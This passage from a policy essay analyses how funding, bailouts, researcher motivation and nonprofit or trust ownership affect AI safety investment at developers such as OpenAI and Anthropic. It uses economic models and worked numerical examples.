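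These revenue figures should not be read as audited accounts. Half-year and quarterly figures are usually unaudited, and an adjusted profit leaves out some costs chosen by the company. The same caution applies to the $33 billion of revenue for the first three quarters in The American Conservative's *Anthropic Completes Biggest IPO in History* (2026). *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* (Ryan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year, rose by 70 per cent in the third quarter, but this figure is also unaudited.

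Some investors also have reasons to pay that have little to do with the developer's profits. Anthropic's $26 billion of private money was to come from AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which sell chips or computing power to AI developers, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion and the developer spends $6 billion of it on extra chips that cost $2 billion to make. The chipmaker makes a $4 billion profit on the sale, so it breaks even if its shares end up worth only $6 billion.

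Like the single rich bank, Google and Meta can fund much of their AI work themselves, out of advertising profits. Their founders also hold most of the votes, so outside investors have little power to slow them. Investors who can refuse money have the most influence over a developer that spends more than it earns and has no wealthy parent, which in late 2026 mainly meant OpenAI.

A state-owned laboratory would lose even this limited restraint. Its budget would depend on Congress, which can refuse money but doesn't lose its own when a project fails. Congress does sometimes stop paying, as it did in 1993 when it cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion. Most of the cost still lay ahead, so finishing the project wasn't obviously worthwhile, even ignoring the money already spent. Officials who thought they were in a race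 with China would probably find an AI laboratory harder to cancel.

### Profit, danger and slow research

Investors refuse to fund a company when they expect too little profit, which isn't the same as expecting too much danger. The table compares two hypothetical models, with amounts in billions of dollars. As in an earlier example, the company would pay for only 4 per cent of the harm its model caused.

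| | Unprofitable but harmless model | Profitable but dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 20 | 20 |
| Expected revenue | 15 | 30 |
| Expected harm to outsiders | 0 | 40 |
| Harm the company would pay for | 0 | 1.6 |
| Expected profit | −5 | +8.4 |
| Expected result for everyone together | −5 | −30 |

Investors would fund the dangerous model and not the harmless one. In practice, a general shortage of money slows all training, including that of dangerous models, so investors who withhold money can still reduce risk, though unintentionally.

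Anthropic's share sale supports this view. Its prospectus had dozens of pages on risks, including the possibility of people losing control of AI, and investors still paid more than the company had planned to ask. When trading opened, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. That didn't deter buyers either, perhaps because they thought that safety was good for business or that the promise would cost little. Investors care more about danger once it becomes an expense. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in the same week, and a large enough award might affect OpenAI's share price.

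A hard budget can also reduce safety investment directly, because a developer that is short of $10 billion has to cut something, and customers notice a missing model sooner than missing monitoring.

A soft budget removes some of this pressure. In the earlier worked example of quality shading, a private owner saved $20 million on costs and lowered quality by $10 million. If the government covered half of his costs, he would keep only half of each saving and would look for fewer of them. He would save $10 million and lower quality by $5 million, which is the social optimum. He reaches the exact optimum only because each dollar saved in that example does 50 cents of damage, but in general an owner who keeps less of the savings has less reason to cut corners.

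Hard budgets also discourage slow research, as Dewatripont and Maskin show in an extension of their model. Suppose a capable manager can choose a slow project that requires two payments of $10 million and returns $24 million. Halfway through, investors can't tell it from a bad project that would return $8 million, so they will make the second payment only if at least one in eight unfinished projects is good. Managers who expect a refusal choose quick projects instead. Nearly all the unfinished projects are then bad, and the investors are right to refuse. A single rich lender would have financed the slow project, along with some bad ones.

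Research on controlling AI systems much smarter than today's is so slow that, after two years, an outsider may be unable to tell a promising line of work from a dead end. A state-owned laboratory could keep paying for the research anyway, and this may be the best argument for a soft budget.

Still, a soft budget doesn't ensure that the extra money goes to safety. The managers Kornai described used it to expand, and a laboratory that cared mostly about capability would spend it on larger training runs. A government could instead promise to cover overruns on safety research while firmly capping training spending, but the laboratory would then have a reason to describe capability work as safety work.

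### Developers too important to fail

A private developer can also have a soft budget if investors expect the government to rescue it. Suppose a $20 billion training run has a 30 per cent chance of earning $50 billion and otherwise earns nothing. It returns $15 billion on average, so investors refuse to fund it. If they expect the government to refund half the cost after a failure, the average return rises to $22 billion and they fund it.

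*Private Profits and Public Business*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, examines why governments struggle to refuse such rescues. In banking, electricity and defence, the collapse of an essential company could do so much harm that officials feel compelled to save it, even if they had threatened to let it fail. A company that becomes the government's only supplier can demand more money even without a crisis, for example to cover cost overruns on a defence project.

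A company may even choose to stay unprofitable so that the government will subsidize it. *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) describes a model by Ilya Segal in which a monopoly can invest in lower costs but may prefer not to. Suppose a sole AI provider would earn $2 billion a year if it cut its costs and lose $1 billion if it didn't. If its services are worth $8 billion to the public and it can bargain for half of that as a subsidy, it earns $3 billion by staying inefficient, which is the $4 billion subsidy minus the $1 billion loss. This strategy fails when there are many competitors, because the government would let a failing company close and rely on the others.

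Government support for AI developers was the main issue in a public argument in November 2025. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps the government to help finance its chips. She spoke of a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would let OpenAI borrow more cheaply. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI wasn't seeking one and that the word had muddied her point.

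The next day David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the United States had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Altman also said that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions. He acknowledged having discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. In October OpenAI had also asked the White House to extend a 35 per cent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and electrical equipment.

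Sacks makes the same point about competition as Segal, and it is reasonable as long as the developers can replace one another. It would be weaker if the armed forces had built their systems around one developer's model, or if several developers failed together, which is likely in a crash because they depend on the same investors and suppliers. An adviser's statement also does not bind a later administration in a crisis.

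Some public money has since reached the industry indirectly. Later that month the Energy Department lent $1 billion to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. The government shareholdings discussed in 2026 would give the Treasury a financial interest in keeping developers in business, though they wouldn't guarantee any developer's debts.

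The terms of a rescue matter as much as its likelihood. Guriev notes that in the rescues after the 2008 financial crisis, governments dismissed chief executives and wiped out shareholders, so owners still had a reason to avoid failure. A government that took over a bankrupt AI developer, as Schneier and Sanders suggested, could do the same. But the government would then own the laboratory, and the laboratory's managers, having just seen the state rescue it, would have little reason to expect a refusal the next time they needed money.

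## Where safety researchers choose to work

A government that rescued a failing AI developer could still lose the developer's researchers. Bonuses can't buy most safety work, so that work depends on people who would do it properly without a bonus, and those people can choose where to work.

### Working for a mission

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and incentives with motivated agents*, modelled workers who care about their employer's mission. A worker's effort determines the chance that a project succeeds. The employer can pay a bonus for success, and a worker who shares the mission also gets satisfaction when the project succeeds.

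Suppose that a successful project is worth $800,000 to a laboratory, and that a researcher must put in effort worth $500,000 × *e*² to give the project a chance *e* of success. Her chance of success is then her bonus plus her satisfaction, divided by $1 million. A larger bonus makes her work harder, but the laboratory has to pay it on every success. The table shows the bonus that leaves the laboratory with the most money before any fixed salary, assuming she has no better offer.

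| Researcher | Value she puts on success | Best bonus | Chance of success | Laboratory's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the mission | $400,000 | $200,000 | 60% | $360,000 |
| Shares a little of it | $100,000 | $350,000 | 45% | $203,000 |
| Cares only about money | $0 | $400,000 | 40% | $160,000 |

The researcher who shares the employer's mission achieves more for half the bonus than the one who doesn't. Employers gain from hiring such people, who are also happier working for them, so Besley and Ghatak expect competition for staff to match researchers with employers whose mission they share. Employers can then rely less on bonuses to motivate staff.

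Much safety work carries no bonus for results, and without one the chances of success in the table fall to 40, 10 and 0 per cent. A shared mission helps when the laboratory can pay for results, but without a bonus hardly anything gets done unless the researcher shares the mission.

Besley and Ghatak also warn that matching can entrench bureaucratic conservatism and resistance to innovation. Staff who joined a state-owned laboratory for its safety mission would probably resist a minister who wanted faster releases, but they might also resist a director who wanted to replace a safety method they believed in.

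Strong rewards can be necessary even when staff are motivated. *Power of Incentives with Motivated Agents in Public Organizations* models a regulator that hires an altruistic agent who knows more than it does about the people he serves. The best contract in the model is high-powered for some of these people and never simply reimburses the agent's costs.

### Who gains from extra effort

Even a devoted researcher may hold back if her extra effort only makes the owner richer. Francois (2000), in *'Public service motivation' as an argument for government provision*, worked out when a government agency can get more effort from such people than a profit-maximising firm can, based on who keeps the savings from that effort.

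Suppose a researcher could spend her weekend finishing a safety test that her company needs before it can release a model. If she goes home, the company will pay a contractor $5,000 to finish the test, so her work would save the company money without making the model safer. In a state laboratory, a manager who can't keep any savings has less reason to find a replacement, so the test might stay unfinished. Her work makes a difference there, so she is more likely to give up her weekend. Francois (2003) argues in *Not-For-Profit Provision of Public Services* that care for a service motivates effort only if workers believe their effort affects the final level of provision.

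The government's advantage here comes from having a lax manager. If the laboratory has a soft budget, its manager may hire the contractor too, which would shrink the advantage.

For some kinds of safety research, the argument favours working at a company. If a danger threatens only outsiders and no rule requires a test for it, a profit-seeking company won't pay a contractor to look for it. A researcher there who looks for it in her own time is therefore doing work that nobody else would do. She might reasonably choose the least careful company that will hire her, although it may ignore what she finds.

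### Pay, computing power and citizenship

Governments pay much less than AI companies. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, which had more than 100 technical staff, advertised technical jobs with total pay of £65,000 to £145,000. More than half of the top figure was an allowance on top of the civil service salary. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started with up to $10 million from Congress in 2024. Most federal salaries were capped at $195,200 in 2025, when Anthropic was advertising research jobs at more than $300,000 a year, excluding equity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though such offers went mainly to people who make models more capable.

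Some well-known researchers have taken government jobs. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of the UK AI Safety Institute. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. A few such people can do a lot for an institute that tests other developers' models, but a state laboratory that trained its own would need hundreds of researchers, many of whom would join for reasons other than safety.

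The next table shows how researchers might choose among employers. Suppose a researcher would give up *m* dollars a year to work for an employer that put safety first and gave her all the computing power she needed. A company with a stated safety purpose pays her $500,000 but gives her only half of that benefit, worth *m*/2 dollars a year to her, because it also has products to sell.

| State laboratory | Pay | Satisfaction | She prefers it to the company if *m* is above |
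|---|---|---|---|
| Safety mission | $200,000 | All of *m* | $600,000 |
| Safety mission, better pay | $350,000 | All of *m* | $300,000 |
| Safety mission, but too little computing power to do more than three-quarters of her work | $200,000 | 75% of *m* | $1.2 million |
| Military mission | $200,000 | 20% of *m* | No value is high enough |

A shortage of computing power at the state laboratory also puts off the most committed researchers, because they would go there to get the work done. If the shortage halved what a researcher could do there, she would not leave the company, however much she cared about safety. The company's conduct matters too. If it dropped its safety purpose, and the satisfaction she got from working there fell from 50 to 20 per cent of what the state laboratory offers, the threshold in the first row would fall from $600,000 to $375,000.

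A military laboratory would attract different people, who care about national defence and may be just as able. They would probably work hard to stop foreign spies from stealing a model, but perhaps less hard on dangers to people outside the programme. Military work has also driven AI staff away. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, some resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over its agreement with the Pentagon.

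Many researchers could not join a secret laboratory. American agencies can normally hire only citizens, and with rare exceptions only citizens can get a security clearance. The British civil service also takes Irish and many Commonwealth citizens, but the usual clearance for secret work generally requires about five years' residence in the UK. A large share of the leading AI researchers in the United States came from abroad, many of them from China. A state laboratory could give foreigners unclassified work, as American nuclear weapons laboratories do, but it would be hard for them to look for dangers in a secret model without access to its weights.

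### Does higher pay attract the wrong people?

A government could narrow the pay gap, but officials often worry that higher pay attracts people who care less about the work. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, tested this in Mexico in 2011, when the federal government was hiring 350 community development agents for some of its poorest and most violent municipalities. The monthly wage on offer was 5,000 pesos (about $500) at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at 41 others. The 2,254 candidates sat a three-hour exam on reasoning, personality and motivation for public service.

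The higher wage attracted people who had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs. They scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the reasoning test and also scored higher on public service motivation. Their integrity scores were about the same.

In theory, if ability and motivation are unrelated, a higher wage attracts abler people who care less. If abler people also tend to care more, a higher wage improves both, as it did in Mexico. Whether the most talented AI researchers tend to care more about safety is an open question that the Mexican result can't settle.

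The motivation scores came from what candidates wrote about themselves while applying for a job. They signed an honour code, and Dal Bó and colleagues found no pattern in the answers that suggested much exaggeration, but candidates still had reason to sound public-spirited.

Higher pay also filled more jobs. It raised applications by 26 per cent, though that could be chance, and the share of chosen candidates who took the job by 35 per cent. Dal Bó and colleagues calculate that 1 per cent more pay brings in about 2 per cent more recruits. Candidates often turned down jobs in distant or violent places, but the higher wage partly offset this in the worse municipalities. A government could similarly pay researchers extra to work at a remote, heavily guarded site. But the Mexican wages differed by only a third, while an AI company may pay several times as much as a government.

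The Mexican experiment tested who applied and who accepted, while *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) also followed recruits into the job. In 2010 Zambia's government was hiring community health workers for remote areas. In half of 48 districts, chosen at random, the recruitment posters stressed the chance to become a nurse or clinical officer, and in the other half, service to the community. All recruits then trained together for a year and learned the same facts about promotion, so any later difference in their work should come from who had applied.

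On average, the career posters attracted applicants with better exam results and a little less concern for the community, though the difference in concern could have been due to chance. Among the best-qualified applicants, concern was equally high in both groups. Ashraf and colleagues explain that able people have better alternatives, so those who still apply for a modest job must care about it. The selection panels mostly chose well-qualified applicants, so they got more able recruits who were no less concerned for the community.

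The recruits from the career districts made 29 per cent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. The share of young children who were underweight was 25 per cent lower in the areas they served. Promotion turned out to be rare, and only five of the 307 health workers who started in 2012 had applied for higher training by 2019. James Wintrup criticised the trial in a 2021 article, "Promising careers?", and raised the possibility that such experiments could do harm. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues replied that his critique rested on misunderstandings.

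A third experiment had the opposite result. Ashraf and colleagues cite work by Erika Deserranno, who found that expecting higher earnings discouraged public-spirited people from applying for a charity job that involved both selling goods and promoting health. Jobs at AI companies also combine sales with a social purpose, so they resemble this job more than they resemble either government job.

These experiments support paying safety researchers in government more, as long as whoever hires them can recognise talent. Their main weakness as a guide to AI is that they drew on people who mostly lacked paid work, whereas leading AI researchers already have well-paid jobs. Just over half of the Zambians qualified to apply had done no paid work in the previous year, and only 14 per cent of the Mexican candidates had a job when they applied. By the reasoning of Ashraf and colleagues, low government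 pay should be an even stricter test of commitment for AI researchers, but one that very few of them pass.

High pay might also change what people care about over time. Besley and Ghatak (2016), in *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, model a population in which rewards influence how many people are motivated by the work itself, and this in turn influences the rewards. In the model, either everyone or no one is motivated this way in the long run. Average income is the same in both cases, but people are better off when everyone is motivated by the work. A more productive economy is more likely to end up with no one motivated by it. The AI industry is very productive, so if the model applies there, later generations of safety researchers may care less about the work itself than the first did.

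### How a takeover could drive out safety work

When a government takes over a company, the staff get an employer they did not choose. Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers. Thirty care deeply about safety and do 0.8 units of safety work each, and the other 70 do 0.2 units each, for a total of 38 units. If the government takes over the company and gives it a military mission, and 20 of the 30 resign, the company loses a fifth of its safety researchers but 42 per cent of its safety work.

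The government could then hire 20 replacements who do 0.2 units each. It would again have 100 safety researchers and the same budget, so it could truthfully report that it had maintained its safety investment. But the 100 researchers would do only 26 units of safety work, about a third less than before the takeover.

Staff may also leave if a government takeover breaks promises about pay. In Deserranno's study, health promoters who earned less than they had been led to expect were 14 percentage points more likely to drop out within two years. Employees with shares in an AI developer would have much more to lose if the government paid little for those shares. Capability researchers might also leave, and if enough of them did, the laboratory would build dangerous models more slowly.

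A government takeover could also attract safety researchers. If the old owners had cut corners to release products, a government with a credible safety mission might keep researchers who were about to leave and rehire some who already had. But researchers know that the next administration could change that mission, which makes it harder to trust. A government that wants to keep them should settle the laboratory's purpose before the takeover, since those with the strongest views will probably decide within weeks.

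### What a public resignation can show

Outsiders often treat resignations as a sign of how a developer handles safety. In January 2025 Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier, wrote that the pace of AI development terrified him. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in a public resignation letter that the world was in peril and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Neither published figures on his former employer's safety spending. Their complaints were mostly about the pace of the industry or the state of the world, and a researcher at a company that spent generously on safety could share them.

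A public resignation over safety is still some evidence that a company is careless. Suppose that in any year a careless company has a 60 per cent chance of such a resignation, and a careful one 30 per cent. Someone who thought a company equally likely to be careless or careful should put the chance that it is careless at 67 per cent after one resignation. A second would raise that to 80 per cent if the two were unrelated. But colleagues often leave over the same dispute, in which case the second resignation adds very little evidence.

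Counting resignations can make the better company look worse. If a company has 300 safety researchers and 1 per cent of them resign publicly in protest each year, it will have three such resignations. A company with 20 safety researchers will have only one, even if they are five times as likely to resign this way, and a company with no safety researchers will have none.

Silence from staff is also hard to interpret. Exit agreements like those OpenAI used until 2024 can keep former staff quiet, and so can shares they haven't yet been able to sell. At a secret state laboratory, an employee who explained her resignation in detail could go to prison for revealing classified information. If a government took over a developer and the public resignations stopped, the staff might be more satisfied or only less free to speak.

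A resignation is most useful when it includes a claim that others can check, such as Leike's complaint about computing power. Reporters could ask his former colleagues about it, and their answers revealed far more about OpenAI's safety investment than his departure did.

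## Nonprofit and public-benefit ownership

Researchers who distrust both companies and governments may prefer a developer with no owner to enrich. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. A nonprofit can earn more than it spends, but the people who control it cannot take the surplus as profit. In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that this ban reassures customers who can't judge what they are buying, because the people in charge gain less by cheating them. According to *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, this is still the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist.

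### A founder who can't keep the savings

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turns Hansmann's argument into a model. A founder collects the price of a product before choosing its quality, which no court can verify. If he runs a for-profit company, he keeps whatever he doesn't spend. If he runs a nonprofit, he can only spend the surplus on perquisites, such as better offices or shorter hours, which he values at a fraction *d* of their cost. Either way, delivering poor quality hurts his reputation or his conscience.

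Suppose that careful work on an AI model costs $20 million and careless work $5 million, and that the founder would give up $10 million to avoid the harm careless work does to his reputation and conscience. In a for-profit company, careless work saves him $15 million, so he chooses it. In a nonprofit with *d* = 0.5, the same saving is worth only $7.5 million to him, so he works carefully. Customers foresee this difference and pay $30 million less for the company's product.

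| What customers pay for careful work | Founder's gain from a company | Founder's gain from a nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| $90 million | $45 million | $35 million |

In general, he chooses nonprofit status if

(b + m)(qₙ − q_f) − [c(qₙ) − c(q_f)] > (1 − d)[Pₙ − c(qₙ)]

Here qₙ and q_f are the quality that a nonprofit and a company would deliver, *c* is its cost, and Pₙ is the nonprofit's price. For each unit of missing quality, the founder loses *b* and customers pay *m* less. The left side is his gain from committing himself to better quality, which is $25 million in the example. The right side is what he loses by taking the surplus as perquisites, which is $15 million in the first row and $35 million in the second. (Glaeser and Shleifer's printed proposition has the effect of *m* backwards, but their proof has it right.)

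The condition explains why a very profitable organisation is unlikely to be a nonprofit. Glaeser and Shleifer add that the commitment is worthless if, after customers have paid, the founder can convert the nonprofit into a company and keep the profits.

If the harm instead falls on outsiders and customers deduct nothing for careless work, the left side falls to −$5 million and the founder prefers a company. He would still work carefully if he ran a nonprofit, because his own trade-off is the same. Nonprofit status therefore improves safety when the harm falls on third parties, but the founder has no commercial reason to choose it. Donations can give him a reason. In the model, a gift to a company doesn't change quality, but a gift to a nonprofit leaves the founder with more perquisites than he can enjoy, and so with less reason to cut costs.

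*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) disputes the whole argument because careless work also saves effort, which benefits a nonprofit's managers as much as anyone. The disagreement depends on whether those managers care about quality at all. If they don't (*b* = 0), Glaeser and Shleifer's nonprofit also does the cheapest possible work. In *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*, Vlassopoulos (2009) found that a for-profit company is the better form when repeated dealings let it build a reputation. That probably applies only to faults that AI customers notice.

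Glaeser and Shleifer assume a founder who prefers money to perquisites, but the founder of an AI laboratory may mainly want to build the most capable model, and a nonprofit can spend its surplus on that. In that case the founder's *d* is close to 1, and nonprofit status hardly reduces the temptation to take computing power away from safety work.

### Which owner cares more

In *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, Besley and Ghatak (2001) consider a project that benefits two parties whether or not they run it. They conclude that the party that values the project more should own it, even if the other party does all the investing.

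In their example, a government can improve a school at a cost of 2. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity that has money but can't do the work itself. If the government owns the school, it will keep the improved school running anyway, so the charity gets its 5 without paying. The government foresees this and doesn't invest. If the charity owns the school, it can't benefit without the government's continued help, so the two split the total value of 6 evenly. The government's share of 3 covers its cost, so it invests.

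Suppose that AI safety research is also worth 1 to a government and 5 to a nonprofit, and that both do some of it. Suppose too that half the benefit of either side's work is lost if the other has to continue without it. The table shows how much each side gains from doing work with a combined value of 6 to the two of them.

| Owner | Government's gain from its own work | Nonprofit's gain from its own work |
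|---|---|---|
| Government | 1 | 4 |
| Nonprofit | 2 | 5 |
| Both, and neither can proceed without the other | 3 | 3 |

The government and the nonprofit both have more reason to work when the nonprofit is the owner. Joint ownership is better still if the government does most of the work.

For AI, this favours a safety nonprofit over a government that counts only its own citizens' losses, even if the government supplies the computers and the money. But valuing something in this model means being willing and able to pay for it, since the charity ends up paying the government 2. A nonprofit that cared about all of humanity but had no money couldn't make that payment. A government that acted on Jones's estimate of what Americans stand to lose would value safety more than any nonprofit could afford to.

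The result is also fragile. The more caring owner's advantage can disappear if the two parties disagree about how to run the project, and people who care about AI safety disagree strongly about method. A charity that could hand its school to the government if talks failed would lose its bargaining position. Müller and Schmitz (2017), in *Optimal ownership of public goods in the presence of transaction costs*, showed that government ownership can be best even when the nonprofit cares more, if starting negotiations is costly. According to *Government versus private ownership of public goods*, bargaining problems also make the best owner depend on the technology. Kusterer and Schmitz found support for the ordinary theory of ownership in a laboratory experiment with 480 participants, but less for Besley and Ghatak's version.

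Besley and Ghatak also conclude that a company that doesn't value the project at all should own it only if the company's contribution matters much more than the government's. This is roughly the argument for leaving AI with companies, which have most of the skilled staff.

### OpenAI's foundation

In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit set up a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited profit, capped at 100 times their investment for those in the first round. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and chose its own members. Investors, including Microsoft, had no vote, though Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023.

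On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he hadn't been "consistently candid" with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them also stood to lose money if a planned sale of their shares collapsed. Altman was reinstated five days after his dismissal, even though the investors had no right to overturn the board's decision. Three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

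A law firm concluded in March 2024 that OpenAI's board had acted within its powers when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and that it had done so because trust had broken down, not because of worries about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If that is true, the breakdown in trust was at least partly about safety.

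*Private Profits and Public Business* proposes that where a government depends on one essential company, people other than shareholders might get board seats and a say in hiring and firing its top managers. OpenAI's board had a stronger version of that power but had to reverse its firing of the CEO. Hart's point about the mine manager explains why, since the right to dismiss someone gives a board little control if the staff will leave with him.

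In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) soon listed "OpenAI (for now)" alongside Novo Nordisk and IKEA, which are controlled by foundations. To make the change, OpenAI needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, because they enforce charity law. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

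The recapitalisation of October 2025 turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and removed the limits on investors' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion at the time, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). The attorneys general agreed not to object on several conditions:

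- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' returns.
- A safety committee of the foundation can order the company to take precautions, up to halting a release, even if the company's own rules would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, and within a year at least one other foundation director must also be independent of the company's board.

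The second condition is stricter than ordinary public benefit law, which only requires directors to balance the two aims. The last condition was necessary because the two boards started with almost the same members, and directors who sit on both would otherwise have been supervising themselves.

The foundation's directors can't keep its gains for themselves, but the foundation still needs them for its charitable work. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a delay that cut OpenAI's value by 2 per cent would cost a foundation with a quarter of the shares about $6 billion. The foundation had pledged $25 billion to health and to protecting society against AI's dangers, so its charitable commitments give it a reason to avoid delays.

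Musk, who helped found OpenAI and paid for much of its early work, sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had betrayed the charity. According to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the recapitalisation. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. SFist reported that an antitrust question about OpenAI's and Microsoft's fundraising was still open.

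Musk runs a rival developer, so he had reasons other than charity to sue, but the court didn't decide whether the conversion broke a promise to donors. Glaeser and Shleifer's theory requires conversion to be hard. In OpenAI's case, two attorneys general had to intervene to make it somewhat harder, and they accepted conditions instead of forbidding it.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In 2023 it described a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of stock that at first let them choose some of the directors and since late 2024 has let them choose a majority. They were slow to use this power, and by mid-2025 had filled only two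 of the five board seats.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors? | The foundation | The trust can choose a majority, and shareholders choose the rest |
| Who chooses the people behind them? | The foundation's board picks its own members | The trustees pick their successors, after consulting the company |
| What can they veto? | The foundation's safety committee can halt a release | The trust hears in advance of major changes to the company, but has no published right to block a release |
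| What can investors overturn? | Not the appointments, though they can withhold money | The trust's powers, if a large enough supermajority of shareholders agrees |
| What have share sales changed? | New investors dilute the foundation's claim on profits but not its right to appoint | The public bought about 5 per cent in November 2026 |

Anthropic described the supermajority rule as a precaution in case its experiment failed, and said that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. The trust is therefore secure only while enough voting shareholders support it. The buyers in November's share offering couldn't abolish the trust alone, because even if their shares carried full votes, they would need the support of many existing shareholders.

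The offering also changed who can enforce the company's purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting it. In an unlisted company, they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares, which would be worth about $30 billion at Anthropic's offer price. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. A charity concerned about AI could now afford to bring such a case, though courts usually defer to directors who have weighed the purpose in good faith. Accident victims still can't sue on this ground unless they own shares.

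Since 2020, Delaware has allowed a public benefit corporation to become an ordinary company by a simple majority of shareholder votes, unless its charter requires more.

### Has either form changed a safety decision?

The strongest evidence would be a case in which the foundation or the trust made managers act more safely than they wanted, but no such case is public. OpenAI's board overruled its managers once, in 2023, but the review didn't trace that to a safety decision, and Altman found the resulting board easier to work with. Apparently the foundation's committee has never publicly used its power to halt a release, and accounts of the 2026 pauses credit the two companies' managers.

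Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to weaken its pledge to pause counts against the trust. Under the company's policy, the board approves such changes after consulting the trust. Either the trustees agreed with the change or they couldn't stop it, so the trust did not protect the pledge. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons is a more plausible example of a charter's influence, because directors with a public purpose can more easily defend losing a contract. But Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that American law already gives the directors of ordinary companies considerable freedom to consider things other than immediate profit.

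These forms of ownership may have effects that nobody can see. Managers who expect a committee to block a release may not propose it, and a public purpose may attract staff who would object if the company ignored it. There are too few similar developers with ordinary charters to test this by comparison. In 2025, however, officials outside OpenAI did get a concrete safety power written into its governing documents. So far, the effect of that power depends on whether seven or eight directors are willing to use it.

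### Shareholders in every country

Bostrom's own proposal favours wide share ownership over control by a charity. He imagines one or several listed companies building AGI, whose shares people, pension funds and governments around the world could buy. Any single country might own up to, say, 20 per cent. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively, and the company would spread its data centres over several countries to make seizure harder. Ideally, charities would own a substantial part.

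Bostrom hopes that powerful people everywhere would then have a stake in protecting the company, and that rivals such as China could buy in instead of racing. He also claims that this ownership model is fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's people. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, compared with about 0.96 if all Americans shared a national project equally and nobody else had any of it.

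Safety decisions depend on votes, which can be distributed differently from claims on profit. As an illustration, Bostrom suggests three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If the founders held 1 per cent of the company in 1,000-vote shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. He says that votes, like claims on profit, should ideally be widely spread, but existing founders would have to give theirs up.

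Wide ownership could make a company more careful if shareholders considered all their potential losses when voting. In the earlier example of a worldwide disaster, voting shareholders who together bore 30 per cent of the losses would spend about 4.5 units on safety, slightly more than the nation did. In practice, most small investors leave their votes to fund managers, whose job is to increase the value of the fund.

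Critics object that the plan would protect enormous gains for founders and early investors who, they believe, made the world more dangerous. Bostrom's model allows governments to tax those gains, as long as the taxes don't amount to confiscation. Another objection is that a worldwide share sale would fund larger training runs. Buying existing shares from other investors would largely avoid this, but in the single-company version Bostrom also wants cooperating governments to help the company get a big lead by subsidizing it and restricting its competitors. People who think it is too early for anyone to build AGI have no reason to accept either version.

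The host government would keep its power to block training and products, so a dangerous project would need the consent of both the company and the government, whereas under a national project the government's consent would be enough. But a government that had promised never to take the company over, and whose citizens and pension funds owned much of it, would have to rely on rules alone for safety.

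## Regulating a private developer instead of owning it

Hart and colleagues remarked that one can read any regulation as an incomplete contract. A regulator can enforce only what it can prove, so if a law required the $20 million search from the first example, the company could still save the money by searching carelessly.

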